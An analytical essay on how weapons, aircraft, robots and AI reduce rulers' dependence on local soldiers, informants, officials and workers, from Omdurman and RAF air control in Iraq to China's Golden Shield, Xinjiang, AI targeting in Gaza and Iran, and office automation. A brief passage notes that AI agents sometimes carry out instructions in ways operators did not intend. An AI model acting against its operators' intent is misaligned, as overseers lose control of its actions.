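Cattle stations in northern Australia needed fewer Aboriginal stockmen once their owners had fences and helicopters. Empires had been looking since the 1880s for machines that would let them manage with fewer soldiers.

### The machine gun

Hiram Maxim, an American inventor working in London, built the first fully automatic machine gun in 1884. It used its recoil to reload and fired about 600 rounds a minute, roughly as many as forty trained riflemen. At Omdurman in the Sudan, on 2 September 1898, Herbert Kitchener's army killed about 11,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state, which then ruled the country, and lost 48 men. Artillery, gunboats and ordinary rifles did much of the killing alongside the Maxims.

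Yet about two thirds of Kitchener's 26,000 men were Egyptian or Sudanese, and Britain continued to garrison the Sudan mainly with such troops. When it sent the Egyptian units home in 1924, after the governor-general's murder in Cairo, part of a Sudanese battalion mutinied in Khartoum. In German East Africa, now Tanzania, the defenders of the post of Mahenge used two machine guns to hold off several thousand attackers in August 1905. They were about sixty African soldiers under a German lieutenant, along with several hundred local allies.

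With machine guns, an empire needed fewer local soldiers, but it still needed some. A lieutenant who needed sixty men instead of a thousand could pay them better and recruit them from further away. This weakened the bargaining position of the wider population, but hardly that of the men who worked the guns.

The advantage also depended on keeping such weapons from the other side. In 1890 the colonial powers agreed in Brussels to restrict the sale of modern firearms in most of tropical Africa. Ethiopia, which had bought large numbers of rifles and artillery pieces, destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896.

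### Air control in Iraq

Britain took Iraq from the Ottoman Empire in the First World War and kept it as a League of Nations mandate, a territory it was supposed to prepare for independence. In 1920 much of the country rebelled. Britain had about 60,000 troops there and sent nearly 30,000 more, five in six of them Indian. Corum's *Air Control* puts the cost at £40 million, with 1,040 of Britain's soldiers killed or missing and about 8,450 rebels dead.

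The Royal Air Force was then new, and the army and navy wanted to abolish it. Its chief, Hugh Trenchard, offered to hold Iraq with aircraft for a fraction of the army's cost. On 1 October 1922 an airman took command of all British forces in the country, with eight aircraft squadrons and four armoured car companies. MERIP's *Omissi, Air Power and Colonial Control* (1992), a review of David Omissi's history of the policy, reports that British military spending in Iraq fell from over £20 million to under £3.5 million in 1925.

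Part of this saving came from moving costs to other budgets. The British government announced that it had withdrawn its army, but Indian brigades replaced it and the government of India paid for them. At least one brigade stayed until the 1930s. Iraq's own revenues paid for about 15,000 local levies and police, and the British made 5,000 of these men the core of an Iraqi army. By 1926 this army had six infantry battalions and four cavalry regiments. Aircraft had replaced much of the largely Indian imperial garrison, but Britain had come to rely more on Iraqi soldiers.

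Britain relied on Iraqis for information too. Satia's *Drones* (2014), a history of aerial policing in the Middle East, describes how Iraqis hid from British aeroplanes in watercourses and behind hillocks, although officials believed that nothing could hide in a flat desert. Pilots failed to find whole tribes on the move and quite often bombed the wrong town. The RAF therefore posted intelligence agents called Special Service officers among the tribes to identify the right villages. Custom obliged villagers to welcome a guest, and one account claims that they welcomed an officer even when he told them he was mapping their homes for bombing.

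Arthur Harris, who commanded a squadron in Iraq and later directed Britain's bombing of Germany, reported in 1924 that four or five aircraft could practically wipe out a full-sized village in 45 minutes and kill or injure a third of its people. A single operation often caused a hundred casualties, and other people died of hunger after the RAF destroyed their villages. Officials made little effort to count the dead, and one said assessing the effects was "a matter of guesswork".

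After a Labour government in London complained in 1924, the RAF emphasised that it warned villages before attacking. But Corum shows that officers on the North-West Frontier of India often bombed without warning. Of 182 bombs they dropped there in November 1928, 102 missed the target villages.

The RAF also bombed Iraqi tribes that didn't pay their taxes. The Colonial Office thought this was heavy-handed, but the high commissioner in Iraq insisted, and payment reached a satisfactory level. An aeroplane could reach several districts in a day, so Iraqi taxpayers lost much of the protection that distance and expense gave taxpayers in French West Africa. Aeroplanes reduced people's leverage over taxation without replacing any tax collectors.

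Aircraft alone were not enough to defeat larger revolts. The RAF bombed Sulaymaniyah, the capital of the Kurdish leader Sheikh Mahmud, for months without noticeable effect on his supporters. Army and police columns took three years to drive him into exile, hunting him on the ground while aircraft scouted for them. When he returned in 1930, the British forbade bombing villages because it would win him support. Bombing had only a temporary effect even on small groups, and a tribe that stopped raiding often started again within a year or so.

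The army that Britain built in Iraq became a danger to Britain. In 1941 a nationalist government in Baghdad sent it against the RAF's base at Habbaniya. More than a thousand local levies, most of them Assyrian Christians, helped the British hold the base.

Air control also had political attractions. Satia argues that officials valued its low cost partly because it let them avoid asking taxpayers for money, and its secrecy because the British public had begun to demand a say in foreign policy. Voters at home are slow to object to a war that costs them little and that they hardly hear about, which limits how much they can restrain an empire. During the Arab revolt in Palestine from 1936 to 1939, Harris wanted to drop a large bomb on each village that "speaks out of turn", but the army refused. Palestine had good communications with the outside world, and Corum thinks the inevitable bombing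 mistakes would have brought intense criticism.

The RAF came to believe its own publicity about policing colonies from the air. In 1929 Trenchard proposed that aircraft replace six battalions of the King's African Rifles, the African soldiers who garrisoned Britain's East African colonies. The army opposed the plan. RAF accounts gave the ground forces less and less space, until one written in 1945 left them out completely. American officers later cited this record as proof that aircraft could police a country with few or no ground troops. An institution that promotes a substitute for soldiers has reasons to overlook the soldiers it still relies on, so current claims about robots should be treated with caution.

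### Why mechanised armies did worse

*Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) found that armies with more machines did worse against rebels, which suggests that machines were a poor substitute for soldiers. The paper covers 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, defined as long guerrilla campaigns against a government, with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A government won if it destroyed the insurgents or ended the war without political concessions. The great powers won 81 percent of these wars before the First World War and 40 percent after it. For other states the figure fell from 80 to 33 percent.

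Lyall and Wilson attribute much of this decline to a change in how armies supplied themselves. Until the First World War, soldiers bought, requisitioned or stole most of their supplies where they fought. They had to deal with local people constantly, often brutally, and so got to know them. A modern army brings its fuel and spare parts from home, lives on large bases and travels in vehicles. It therefore has trouble telling insurgents from everyone else, so it punishes the wrong people and drives them to the rebels. Lyall and Wilson call this "information starvation".

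Lyall and Wilson measured mechanisation by the number of soldiers per vehicle and sorted armies into four levels. In wars after 1917, going from the lowest level to the highest cut the estimated chance of a government victory by half, though the margin of error ran from 7 to 89 percent. Since 1945, states that used helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, and states without them won 41 of 103. The comparison between periods is less convincing, because nationalism and the decline of empire also affected these wars, but the result held when they compared wars within the same decade. Being a foreign occupier lowered the chance of victory by 59 percent, so mechanisation was only part of a foreign power's problem.

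To see how information starvation worked, Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions that held neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004.

| | 101st Airborne Division | 4th Infantry Division |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| Daily patrols | 200–250, mostly on foot | 169 by a larger task force, mostly in vehicles |
| Arrests per day | 11 | 33 |
| Insurgent attacks | About 5 a day | Highest known rate of any US Army division |
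| Soldiers lost | 84 | 34 |

In Iraq, the 101st Airborne Division received no tips from residents in May 2003 and about 370 a week by January 2004. Many of its patrols went out with Iraqi forces, who spoke the language and knew the customs. The 4th Infantry Division had too little information to know whom to detain, and an army inspector concluded that it was "grabbing whole villages".

The comparison has weaknesses. The 4th Infantry Division's area included Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace, where the Americans had more enemies than in the 101st's area. Wilson had served as a division's chief of plans in Iraq, and most of the internal records came from the 101st. The 101st's success depended on local people who could leave. In November 2004, months after the division went home, insurgents attacked Mosul, the main city in its area, and most of the police deserted.

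The 101st learned more because its soldiers walked the streets, and more of them died. Robots could walk the streets without putting soldiers at risk, which might give an army both safety and information. But residents told the 101st things partly because its soldiers shared their danger, which robots would not do.

### Tanks that worked

Later studies have made the case against mechanised armies look weaker. *Counterinsurgency Myths & Methods* (Lee, 2025) re-examined Tal Afar, a city in north-western Iraq that American leaders held up in 2005 as a model of winning over the population. When the 3rd Armored Cavalry Regiment arrived, its predecessors could no longer enter the city without unacceptable losses. The regiment drove tanks through the streets to draw fire and locate the insurgents. It built a 12-mile earth bank around the city and attacked in September with 40 air raids in one night.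 Six Americans and more than 150 insurgents died.

The regiment only then set up 26 outposts in the city, recruited Sunni policemen and began to get reliable information from residents. Lee concludes that coercion reduced the violence, and that money and talks with tribes helped only afterwards. This suggests that force can help an army get information, as well as the other way round. A machine army strong enough to dominate a city might therefore begin without local partners, though the Americans in Tal Afar still wanted Iraqi police once they had won.

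In *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, Van Wie summarises two studies he wrote with Jacob Walden. The first found that in Iraq between 2004 and 2008, mechanised units caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot. Van Wie's explanation is that soldiers behind armour have more time to decide and more precise guns, while soldiers under fire in the open shoot back at once. A robot has even less reason to shoot in self-defence, so the finding is the best argument that robot soldiers could be gentler than human ones, provided their commanders want them to be. The second study found that how units fought mattered more than how many vehicles they had. An armoured brigade in Ramadi used its tanks to clear the city, then put its men on foot and in twelve outposts, and violence fell steadily.

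Evidence from other wars gives less support to either side. *Rage and the Machines* (Mehrl 2023) covers conflicts from 1989 to 2016 and finds no relationship between a government's mechanisation and the number of civilians its forces deliberately killed. Rebels killed more civilians when they faced more mechanised governments. Mehrl suggests that weakened rebels can no longer attract support and so turn to force. These studies measure killing, while Lyall and Wilson measured who won, so they don't refute each other. Vehicles seem to help an army take a place but make it harder to govern if the soldiers never get out.

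### What holding territory takes

An army needs to know a target's location for only a few minutes to destroy it, but to hold a district it must be present every day, know who people are, deal with what they do, and keep its own forces supplied.

Machines can already watch people from the air. British officials in the 1920s hoped each villager would imagine that the pilot was looking at him. A modern drone can actually watch a village for days, and people in the border areas of Pakistan have described constant fear of the drones above them. But when Satia wrote, nearly two hundred people supported each patrol by one of the US Air Force's large drones, launching and repairing the aircraft and studying the video. Nearly all of them were in the United States or on American bases, so the air force depended on its own staff instead of local soldiers. Software that studies the video reduces its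 dependence on staff too.

Machines have taken over more of the work of ground soldiers in Ukraine than anywhere else. By 2025, driverless vehicles were carrying ammunition to the front and bringing back the wounded. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade announced that it had taken a position and captured Russian soldiers using only flying and ground robots. Supply, which tied mechanised armies to long roads full of vulnerable trucks, may be the easiest task to automate. But a robot garrison still needs electricity, spare parts and a radio link, and riflemen still hold most of the ground on both sides in Ukraine.

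Identification is harder, because software that can recognise a missile launcher cannot recognise whom a person is loyal to. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. It said officers approved each choice in about twenty seconds, although they knew that roughly one in ten was wrong. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists. That error rate may be acceptable to a commander who doesn't mind killing the wrong people, but not to an administrator who wants the remaining people to obey, because punishing the innocent gives nobody a reason to do so.

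Policing is the hardest job for a machine to take over. A constable has to separate quarrelling neighbours, search a house without wrecking it and listen to people who will talk only if they trust him. Current AI models can speak to residents in their own language, which would have made the 101st somewhat less dependent on Iraqi patrols. No army has yet shown that robots can make an arrest in a crowded house without harming the family. Until they can, a robot garrison will be better at preventing people from doing things than at getting them to cooperate.

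Gaza also shows that an army with advanced technology may still want collaborators. After twenty months of war Israel controlled the air and had destroyed much of the territory, but Hamas was still policing parts of it. In June 2025 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu confirmed that Israel was arming Palestinian clans opposed to Hamas.

### The war on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. Maven uses AI to combine intelligence and help choose targets. Planners can prepare many targets in advance and work on several at once, but the pace leaves little time to check whether a file is out of date.

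One strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

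If the press accounts are right, the targeters did not know that the building was a school, which anyone in the neighbourhood could have told them. Better software would help only if it had newer information.

The bombing caused great destruction but achieved much less politically. Weeks into the war, the Islamic Republic still governed Iran, as it had after large protests that winter. In the autumn of 2001, by contrast, a few hundred American special forces and intelligence officers directed air strikes for the Northern Alliance, an Afghan coalition that was already fighting the Taliban. The Taliban lost Kabul within six weeks. In 2026 the Americans had far better technology but no comparable partner in Iran. Local partners don't guarantee a lasting result, though. The Afghan government that the Americans supported fell in 2021 as they left.

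An attacker may not want a new government, however. If it only wants to stop Iran from shooting down aircraft or building missiles, it can bomb the radars and factories again whenever Iran rebuilds them. It needs no Iranian's cooperation to do this, and Iranians have no leverage over it except the damage they can do in return. But the wars that machines fight most easily differ from those that built empires, because colonial rulers usually wanted taxes, workers and goods, and bombing provides none of these.

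### Arendt's robot soldiers

Arendt thought that robot soldiers would free rulers from their dependence on other people. In *On Violence* she distinguishes power, which belongs to people acting together, from violence, which relies on tools. She argues that no government has ever rested on violence alone. A totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. Even slaveholders, who were outnumbered by their slaves, ruled because they were organised, not because of their weapons. Only robot soldiers could change this, by allowing "one man with a push button" to destroy whomever he pleased.

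Her remark about slaveholders fits colonial garrisons well, since the British in India were also few and organised. It also shows that a robot army would still depend on people to design, repair and command the machines, and those people would have to stay united behind the ruler. The ruler would need fewer supporters than before, and most would live in the ruling country instead of the colony. The single man with the button is an extreme case, though AI that can design and repair machines would bring it closer.

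Arendt also held that a gun can produce perfect obedience but never power. This is less comforting than it sounds to people under foreign rule, because an empire can do without their support if their obedience is enough. La Boétie and Sharp both based their hopes on rulers needing people to enforce that obedience.

### Could robots hold a mine?

An online debate in the spring of 2026 took up the same question for present-day weapons. It began with an essay arguing that democracy spread in modern times partly because armies of ordinary men with guns decided wars, and that governments able to fight with mass-produced smart weapons may need popularity less. An article in Project Syndicate had made a similar argument three years earlier. It argued that both world wars widened the vote because governments had to reward soldiers and their families, and that automated war moves power away from the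 people again. A ruler can also reduce the leverage of one population without machines. According to the article, Russia has already spared the inhabitants of Moscow and St Petersburg by sending mercenaries, prisoners and men from poorer regions to Ukraine.

One participant objected that infantry and gunpowder had beaten mounted knights by about 1500, yet democracy did not follow for centuries. This is a fair criticism of the claim that guns were enough to bring democracy, but they may still have helped once people had organisations that could demand a vote, as the soldiers' politicians did in Senegal and India.

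The sharpest disagreement was about mines. One side argued that a ruler who wants minerals more than taxes doesn't need people to accept him, only robots that can guard the mine. The other side replied that no practical number of robots could protect it from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby. A third participant pointed out that both could be right, depending on whether the ruler was willing to do that.

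The evidence from eastern Congo, where armed groups taxed the mines directly but left households to the chiefs, favours the first side up to a point. A mine is small and its output is valuable, so an outsider can control it with little local help. But its ore has to travel along roads or railways that are much harder to guard. In the oil-producing Niger Delta, armed groups began blowing up pipelines and kidnapping workers on a large scale in 2006, and they shut down a substantial part of Nigeria's output. In 2009 the government offered an amnesty and paid monthly stipends to about 30,000 people, most of whom could still stop the flow of oil even though the oil companies depended little on their labour.

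To extend the earlier illustration to such people, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mine earns 100 a year without local workers and that sabotage would cost its owner 40 a year. Robot guards that prevent the sabotage cost 25 a year, so the owner will pay the neighbours at most 25 a year to leave the mine alone. If the cost of the guards falls to 5, the neighbours can get at most 5.

Now suppose the owner could drive the neighbours away for a single payment of 50. If guarding costs 25 a year, expulsion pays for itself in two years. If guarding costs 5, it takes ten years, so cheaper guards reduce both the owner's concessions and his incentive to expel the neighbours. But if robots also cut the cost of expulsion to 10, it would again pay for itself in two years. The neighbours' safety would then depend on the owner being unwilling to expel them, or on someone else stopping him.

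### Obedience, sabotage and hacking

On 23 April 1930 British forces fired on crowds in Peshawar, near India's north-western border. Two platoons of the Royal Garhwal Rifles, an Indian regiment, then refused to act against the protesters, and the British temporarily withdrew their troops from the city. Robots would not have refused out of sympathy. They obey whoever controls them, which makes control of them more valuable. A mutiny usually spreads from one unit to another and gives officers some warning, whereas machines that run the same software can all fail or change sides at once. AI agents also sometimes carry out instructions in ways their operators did not intend, and their makers cannot yet rule this out.

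Opponents have found cheap ways to interfere with machines. Satia mentions people who used inexpensive software to watch the video from American drones, and others who hid from the drones under wool blankets. On 24 July 2025 an outage of Starlink, the American satellite network that Ukrainian units use to communicate, interrupted their drone operations along the front for about two and a half hours. In September 2024 thousands of pagers carried by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, exploded because Israel had put explosives in them before delivery, and a robot army has many more parts for an enemy to tamper with.

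These weak points do not give villagers back the leverage they had as tax collectors and riflemen, because anyone can stop work but few people can break into a military network. Those who can are more likely to work for a rival state than to live in the occupied district. Foreign help was already one of the strongest predictors of insurgent success in Lyall and Wilson's data.

Cheap drones may be an exception, because rebels can buy them too. In late 2023 a rebel alliance in Myanmar overran scores of army outposts with the help of commercial drones that dropped small bombs. The army then acquired more drones and jamming equipment, and in 2025 it recaptured several of the towns it had lost.

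## Replacing informants, officials and workers with AI

Robots can guard a mine without knowing who lives nearby, but a ruler who wants taxes or obedience needs local knowledge, which colonial officials got from chiefs, clerks and paid informers. Officials who did not know whom to arrest had reason to keep everyone fairly content.

### What informants supplied

Informants noticed what people did, explained it in a language officials understood and guessed what would happen next. Phones, cameras and payment systems now record where people go, whom they call and what they buy. Software can translate widely spoken languages, and China is extending it to smaller ones. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), as reported by the Turkistan Times, describes a state-backed laboratory that develops language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean,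 in order to analyse public opinion and police the internet in minority communities. AsiaNews (2026) describes Chinese proposals to feed data from cameras, satellites, social media and social services into AI models that would warn of unrest before it starts.

These tools don't have to match a good informant, because even incomplete knowledge can let an officer do without a chief, as in the earlier harvest example. But informants also heard what people said at home, and villagers can still keep the tools from picking up those conversations by leaving their phones elsewhere.

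### China's Golden Shield

Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, measured what happened to citizens when their government learned more about them. People who fear arrest hide their opinions, so a dictator cannot tell determined opponents from the mildly discontented. He can still reduce the risk of an uprising through *co-optation*, which means winning obedience with benefits, such as clinics that everyone can use. These benefits will not satisfy the determined opponents, but they keep the mildly discontented from joining them, and a protest needs both groups. If surveillance identifies the determined opponents, the dictator can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

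The Golden Shield is a surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security began in 1998. Its first phase linked databases of residents to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports, and to tools for monitoring the internet. If a blacklisted person bought a ticket to Beijing to petition the government, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop him. The second phase added street cameras, which came into use in three waves of pilot counties: about 50 in 2008, 130 in 2010 and 470 in 2012.

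Xu compared the change in counties that had the system with the change over the same years in counties that did not. This method, difference-in-differences, cancels out lasting differences between places, such as wealth. It works only if the two groups would have changed similarly without the system, and Xu's graphs show that they did before it arrived. The cameras were installed in waves, which suited this method. The first phase had no such timetable, so Xu assumed that 40 prefectures (groups of counties) whose police had won a ministry award for their work on it had finished by 2005, and that the other 280 had not.

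| Outcome | Phase | Difference from other counties |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | Databases | 4 to 12 percent higher |
| Welfare spending | Databases | About 31 million yuan lower per county |
| Agricultural spending | Databases | About 10 million yuan lower per county |
| Education spending | Databases | No clear difference |
| Political detentions | Cameras | About 0.1 more per county each year, against an average of 0.13 |
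| Hospital beds | Cameras | 2.4 percent fewer |
| Grain harvest | Cameras | About 5 percent smaller |

Political detentions therefore nearly doubled, and the increase remained when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest. Public services still grew, but more slowly than in other counties, and welfare spending fell behind by roughly 60 yuan per resident in an average county.

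The evidence on detentions is stronger than the evidence on public services. The spending figures end in 2007, only two years after the first phase. Police forces that won awards may have had ambitious chiefs who would have obtained more money anyway. Harvests are an indirect measure of what a government provides, and the cameras made no clear difference to the number of welfare homes or pupils. But the gap in detentions had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that by then the police had arrested most activists, or that the others had learned to hide.

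This is still the closest measured case of information replacing co-optation, because Xu measured both surveillance and benefits in the same places. In the earlier illustration's terms, the Golden Shield reduced K, the cost of compelling people. But Xu studied a state and its own citizens. Chinese county officials already paid for schools and welfare, and their careers depended on local stability. A foreign ruler who provided few services would have fewer of them to cut, and would be more likely to withdraw other concessions, such as low taxes. Xu also did not count informants, so the study cannot show whether the system replaced any.

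### When both sides have better technology

Phones help people to organise protests as well as helping the police to find them. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, built a model in which technology makes both activities cheaper. A government chooses how much effort, r, to put into stopping its opponents before they can organise. The opposition chooses how much effort, p, to put into organising. The government falls only if its early repression fails and the opposition then succeeds:

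chance of falling = [1 − S(r)] × G(p)

S(r) is the chance that repression stops the opposition early, and G(p) is the chance that the opposition wins if it does organise. The government represses more when it expects more protest, and the opposition makes less effort when it expects more repression.

The simplest version sets S(r) = r and G(p) = p, with effort costs of ar²/2 for the government and bp²/2 for the opposition. Each side increases its effort until the cost of any more would exceed the gain, which gives r = p/a and p = (1 − r)/b. The table uses invented costs.

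| Technology | Repression succeeds early | An organised opposition wins | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (a = 2, b = 1) | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| New, halving both sides' costs | 67% | 67% | 22% |
| New, halving only the opposition's costs | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Dragu and Lupu prove, as a general result of their model, that repression increases even when the technology helps only the protesters, because the government expects more trouble from them. The government may become more or less likely to fall, depending on whether the technology does more to make repression or protest easier.

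They also conclude that a government would block any technology that helped only its opponents. A foreign power that ran a country's phone networks and supplied its AI models would be well placed to do this. But the model leaves out benefits, so it cannot show whether such a power would offer fewer of them. It also treats the loyalty of the police as part of the cost of repression, although their loyalty was often the main uncertainty in colonies.

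### More cameras and more police

Cheaper surveillance has not so far led to fewer police or less violence. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) uses country experts' ratings of how much dictatorships monitored, censored or shut down the internet between 2000 and 2017. When a dictatorship's score rose by one unit, a fairly large change, its chance of facing protests the next year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58 percent. Torture and political killings tended to increase along with digital repression. Frantz and colleagues conclude that digital tools help dictators target their older methods of repression better.

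Their finding is compatible with Xu's, since surveillance can replace benefits while adding to force. But it is less certain than it appears from the numbers, because an expert who thinks a government is becoming harsher may raise its scores for both surveillance and force.

Xinjiang, in north-western China, resembles a colony more than most Chinese regions do. Its Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, are Chinese citizens, but the ruling party's leaders and most of its members belong to the Han majority. After riots in 2009 the government had to fly in nearly 30,000 paramilitary police to restore order. By 2016 Urumqi, the regional capital, had more than 160,000 security cameras.

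It also had about 1,000 people watching the video. In a statement to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Zenz (2018) reported that Xinjiang advertised 100,680 security jobs in the year after Chen Quanguo became its party secretary in August 2016, thirteen times the annual average since 2009. Most were for assistant police, who patrolled, staffed checkpoints and searched phones. By Zenz's estimate, the region then had 478 police for every 100,000 people, compared with 212 in China as a whole. The estimate assumes that the government filled three quarters of the advertised posts.

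Many of the recruits were Uyghurs. They made up 83 percent of those hired in three recruitment drives in Kashgar, though Zenz warns that this sample is not representative. The pay was good for a poor region, and some recruits hoped the job would protect them from persecution. *Securitizing Xinjiang* (Zenz and Leibold 2019) describes this as co-opting Uyghurs into policing their own people. Several of Zenz's sources said that officials threatened minority policemen who tried to resign with detention in re-education camps, where China was holding hundreds of thousands of Muslims. The government needed these men, but they had almost no leverage because it could compel them so easily.

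Software can now do some of what the recruits did, especially watching video and searching phones, and it may do more. *Preventative Policing as Community Detention in Northwest China* describes a Kazakh woman whom police detained in Urumqi in 2017. A scan of her phone showed that she knew a Uyghur woman in Kazakhstan. Her interrogators wanted to capture returning "terrorists", and she was eager to please them, so she telephoned the Uyghur woman. The police needed a frightened acquaintance to make that call, but AI can now imitate a person's voice and might make such a call without her help.

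Minxin Pei, a political scientist who wrote a history of Chinese surveillance, doubts that the system relies mainly on machines. In an interview with the China Leadership Monitor, he estimates that between 9.8 and 15.4 million people, roughly one in a hundred, act as ordinary informants, mostly without pay. Local officials and informants have to check the whereabouts of blacklisted people in person, since anyone can wear a mask or leave a phone at home. On sensitive dates, five people may watch a single target.

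Pei thinks that China can export its equipment but not its informant network, because other governments lack the party's reach into workplaces and neighbourhoods. A foreign ruler would lack that reach too, and would probably be worse off than these governments because fewer people would volunteer to help. But Pei's estimates come from local yearbooks and describe a system built before AI could read and summarise everyone's messages. AI makes intercepted messages more useful, although it provides no information from people who stay off phones and the internet.

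Israel's surveillance of Palestinians is a better guide to ruling foreigners. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Yet Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023 surprised Israel even though it had watched Gaza closely for years. The planners had avoided phones, and Israeli officers had obtained a version of the plan but dismissed it as beyond Hamas's abilities. They lacked a trusted informant who could have told them that Hamas intended to carry it out. Better software might have produced evidence against their judgement, but it would have helped only if they had been willing to reconsider.

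### Protest under surveillance

Within China, facial recognition does seem to reduce protest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found that local unrest led governments to buy more facial-recognition software, which then reduced unrest. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, separates the effect of the software from that of the cameras. It maps cameras using 8.2 million street photographs and compares their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities that had bought facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. They reduced protest within about 200 metres, but some of it may have moved a few streets away.

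The result supports Xu's view that the ability to identify people matters more than making them feel watched. British officials in Iraq had relied on people feeling watched.

Recent counts of protest in China are hard to interpret because censorship affects them. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) logged 846 protests between April and June, 45 percent fewer than a year earlier. But Freedom House attributes much of the fall to a censorship campaign that began in February, after which posts about protest on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by about half. The count for the first eleven months of 2025 had been 48 percent higher than for the same months of 2024, according to the Tibetan Review. In the four months before the Lunar New Year of 2026, Freedom House recorded 60 percent more protests over unpaid wages than a year earlier.

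Most of these protesters were homeowners, workers and villagers with a particular grievance. People who share a building or an employer can gather without much planning, so the police have little to detect beforehand. Surveillance probably works better against a movement that has to organise across a country, as the Indian National Congress did.

### Clerks, tax assessors and interpreters

AI agents can now do nearly all of a colonial clerk's desk work, including reading handwritten forms, comparing a tax return with bank records and drafting a reply. They still sometimes make up facts or misread instructions, and an error in one program can affect a whole country at once.

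Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which began in 2015, shows the harm such an error can do, though it used much simpler software. The program averaged welfare recipients' yearly income across the year, wrongly calculated that the government had overpaid many of them and demanded the money back. The government eventually had to cancel or repay the debts of more than 400,000 people. It did so because the victims could go to court, talk to journalists and vote. Subjects of a foreign power might not be able to do any of these things, and a ruler who gained from the errors would have little reason to look for them.

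Tax assessment needs local knowledge, which made chiefs valuable. In an experiment in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Pablo Balán and colleagues randomly assigned chiefs to collect the property tax in some neighbourhoods and government agents to collect it in others. The chiefs brought in 44 percent more revenue, though they also took more bribes. In a third group of neighbourhoods, agents consulted the chief before collecting. The results suggested that chiefs did better because they knew which households were likely to pay, rather than because they were more persuasive.

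A machine could supply some of that knowledge. In Ghana, James Dzansi and colleagues gave some tax collectors tablets with digital maps that helped them find each property. These collectors delivered 27 percent more bills than those without tablets and collected about twice as much money, apparently because they had more time to learn which households would pay. AI that estimated incomes from phone and payment records could probably help more. In both experiments, however, people still collected the taxes, and most households in Kananga paid nothing, whoever the collector was.

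Interpreters also had power because officials could not check what they said. A dishonest interpreter could sell his services to both sides in a court case. An official with translation software can compare its version with the interpreter's, so the interpreter loses much of this power even if he keeps his job. Translation software is weakest in languages with few written texts, including many African languages. A ruler governing their speakers would still need some of them to supply recordings and correct mistakes, at least at first.

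Machines have more trouble with tasks that require somebody's consent. China divides its towns into small grids, each with its own staff. SSRC's *Under Watchful Eyes* lists their duties, which include updating records and visiting people the government considers a threat to stability. Software could take over the records. But the most important duty is to settle complaints before they grow into protests, and staff lose pay if they fail. A resident may refuse a compromise from a program he believes his enemies control, even if he would accept it from a neighbour he will meet again.

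The Women's War of 1929 in Nigeria shows the limits of better administration. Aerial photographs and phone records might have let the British count the women of the south-east without questioning them, but the women would still have objected once they were told to pay a tax.

Somebody also has to be responsible for the machine's decisions. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and said it would rid public tenders of corruption. That December, prosecutors investigating rigged tenders put the director of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest. Replacing many local officials with software gives more power to the few people who control it, and a foreign ruler could choose all of those people from his own country.

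### Office work across borders

AI is likely to affect office workers abroad first, because software can replace them as soon as a company installs it, while a robot has to reach the workplace.

Companies in rich countries employ millions of people in poorer ones to answer calls, process claims and write code. The Philippines alone had about 1.8 million such workers in 2024. Xiang Hui and colleagues studied Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers who do this kind of work, after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Monthly earnings in the most exposed occupations fell by about 5 percent within months. ChatGPT was then far weaker than the AI agents of 2026, so the study is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

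Companies have also replaced people too early. In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. The next year it began hiring people again because its chief executive thought service quality had suffered.

Call-centre workers stand to lose a lot of income to AI but little leverage, because they never had much. A company could always move its calls from Manila to another city, but the railways of French West Africa could not relocate when their drivers went on strike. The workers' governments stand to lose more leverage, since a country that earns foreign currency from office work would have one less thing to offer a powerful customer.

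### Robots and physical work

Physical work is harder to automate than paperwork because places differ more than documents do. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of them in China, but most did repetitive jobs such as welding or lifting in buildings designed around them. Sewing a shirt is still difficult for a robot because cloth stretches and folds. Bangladesh's clothing factories employ about four million people, and people still pick most of the world's cocoa by hand.

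Mining has gone much further. In Western Australia, Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and has run iron-ore trains without a driver on board since 2019. Staff in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, supervise them. A strike by the few technicians who maintain a driverless railway could still stop it, but an owner can pay a few technicians well or fly in replacements. Colonial economies with a few mines and one railway to the coast, which strikes hurt most, are therefore among the easiest to automate.

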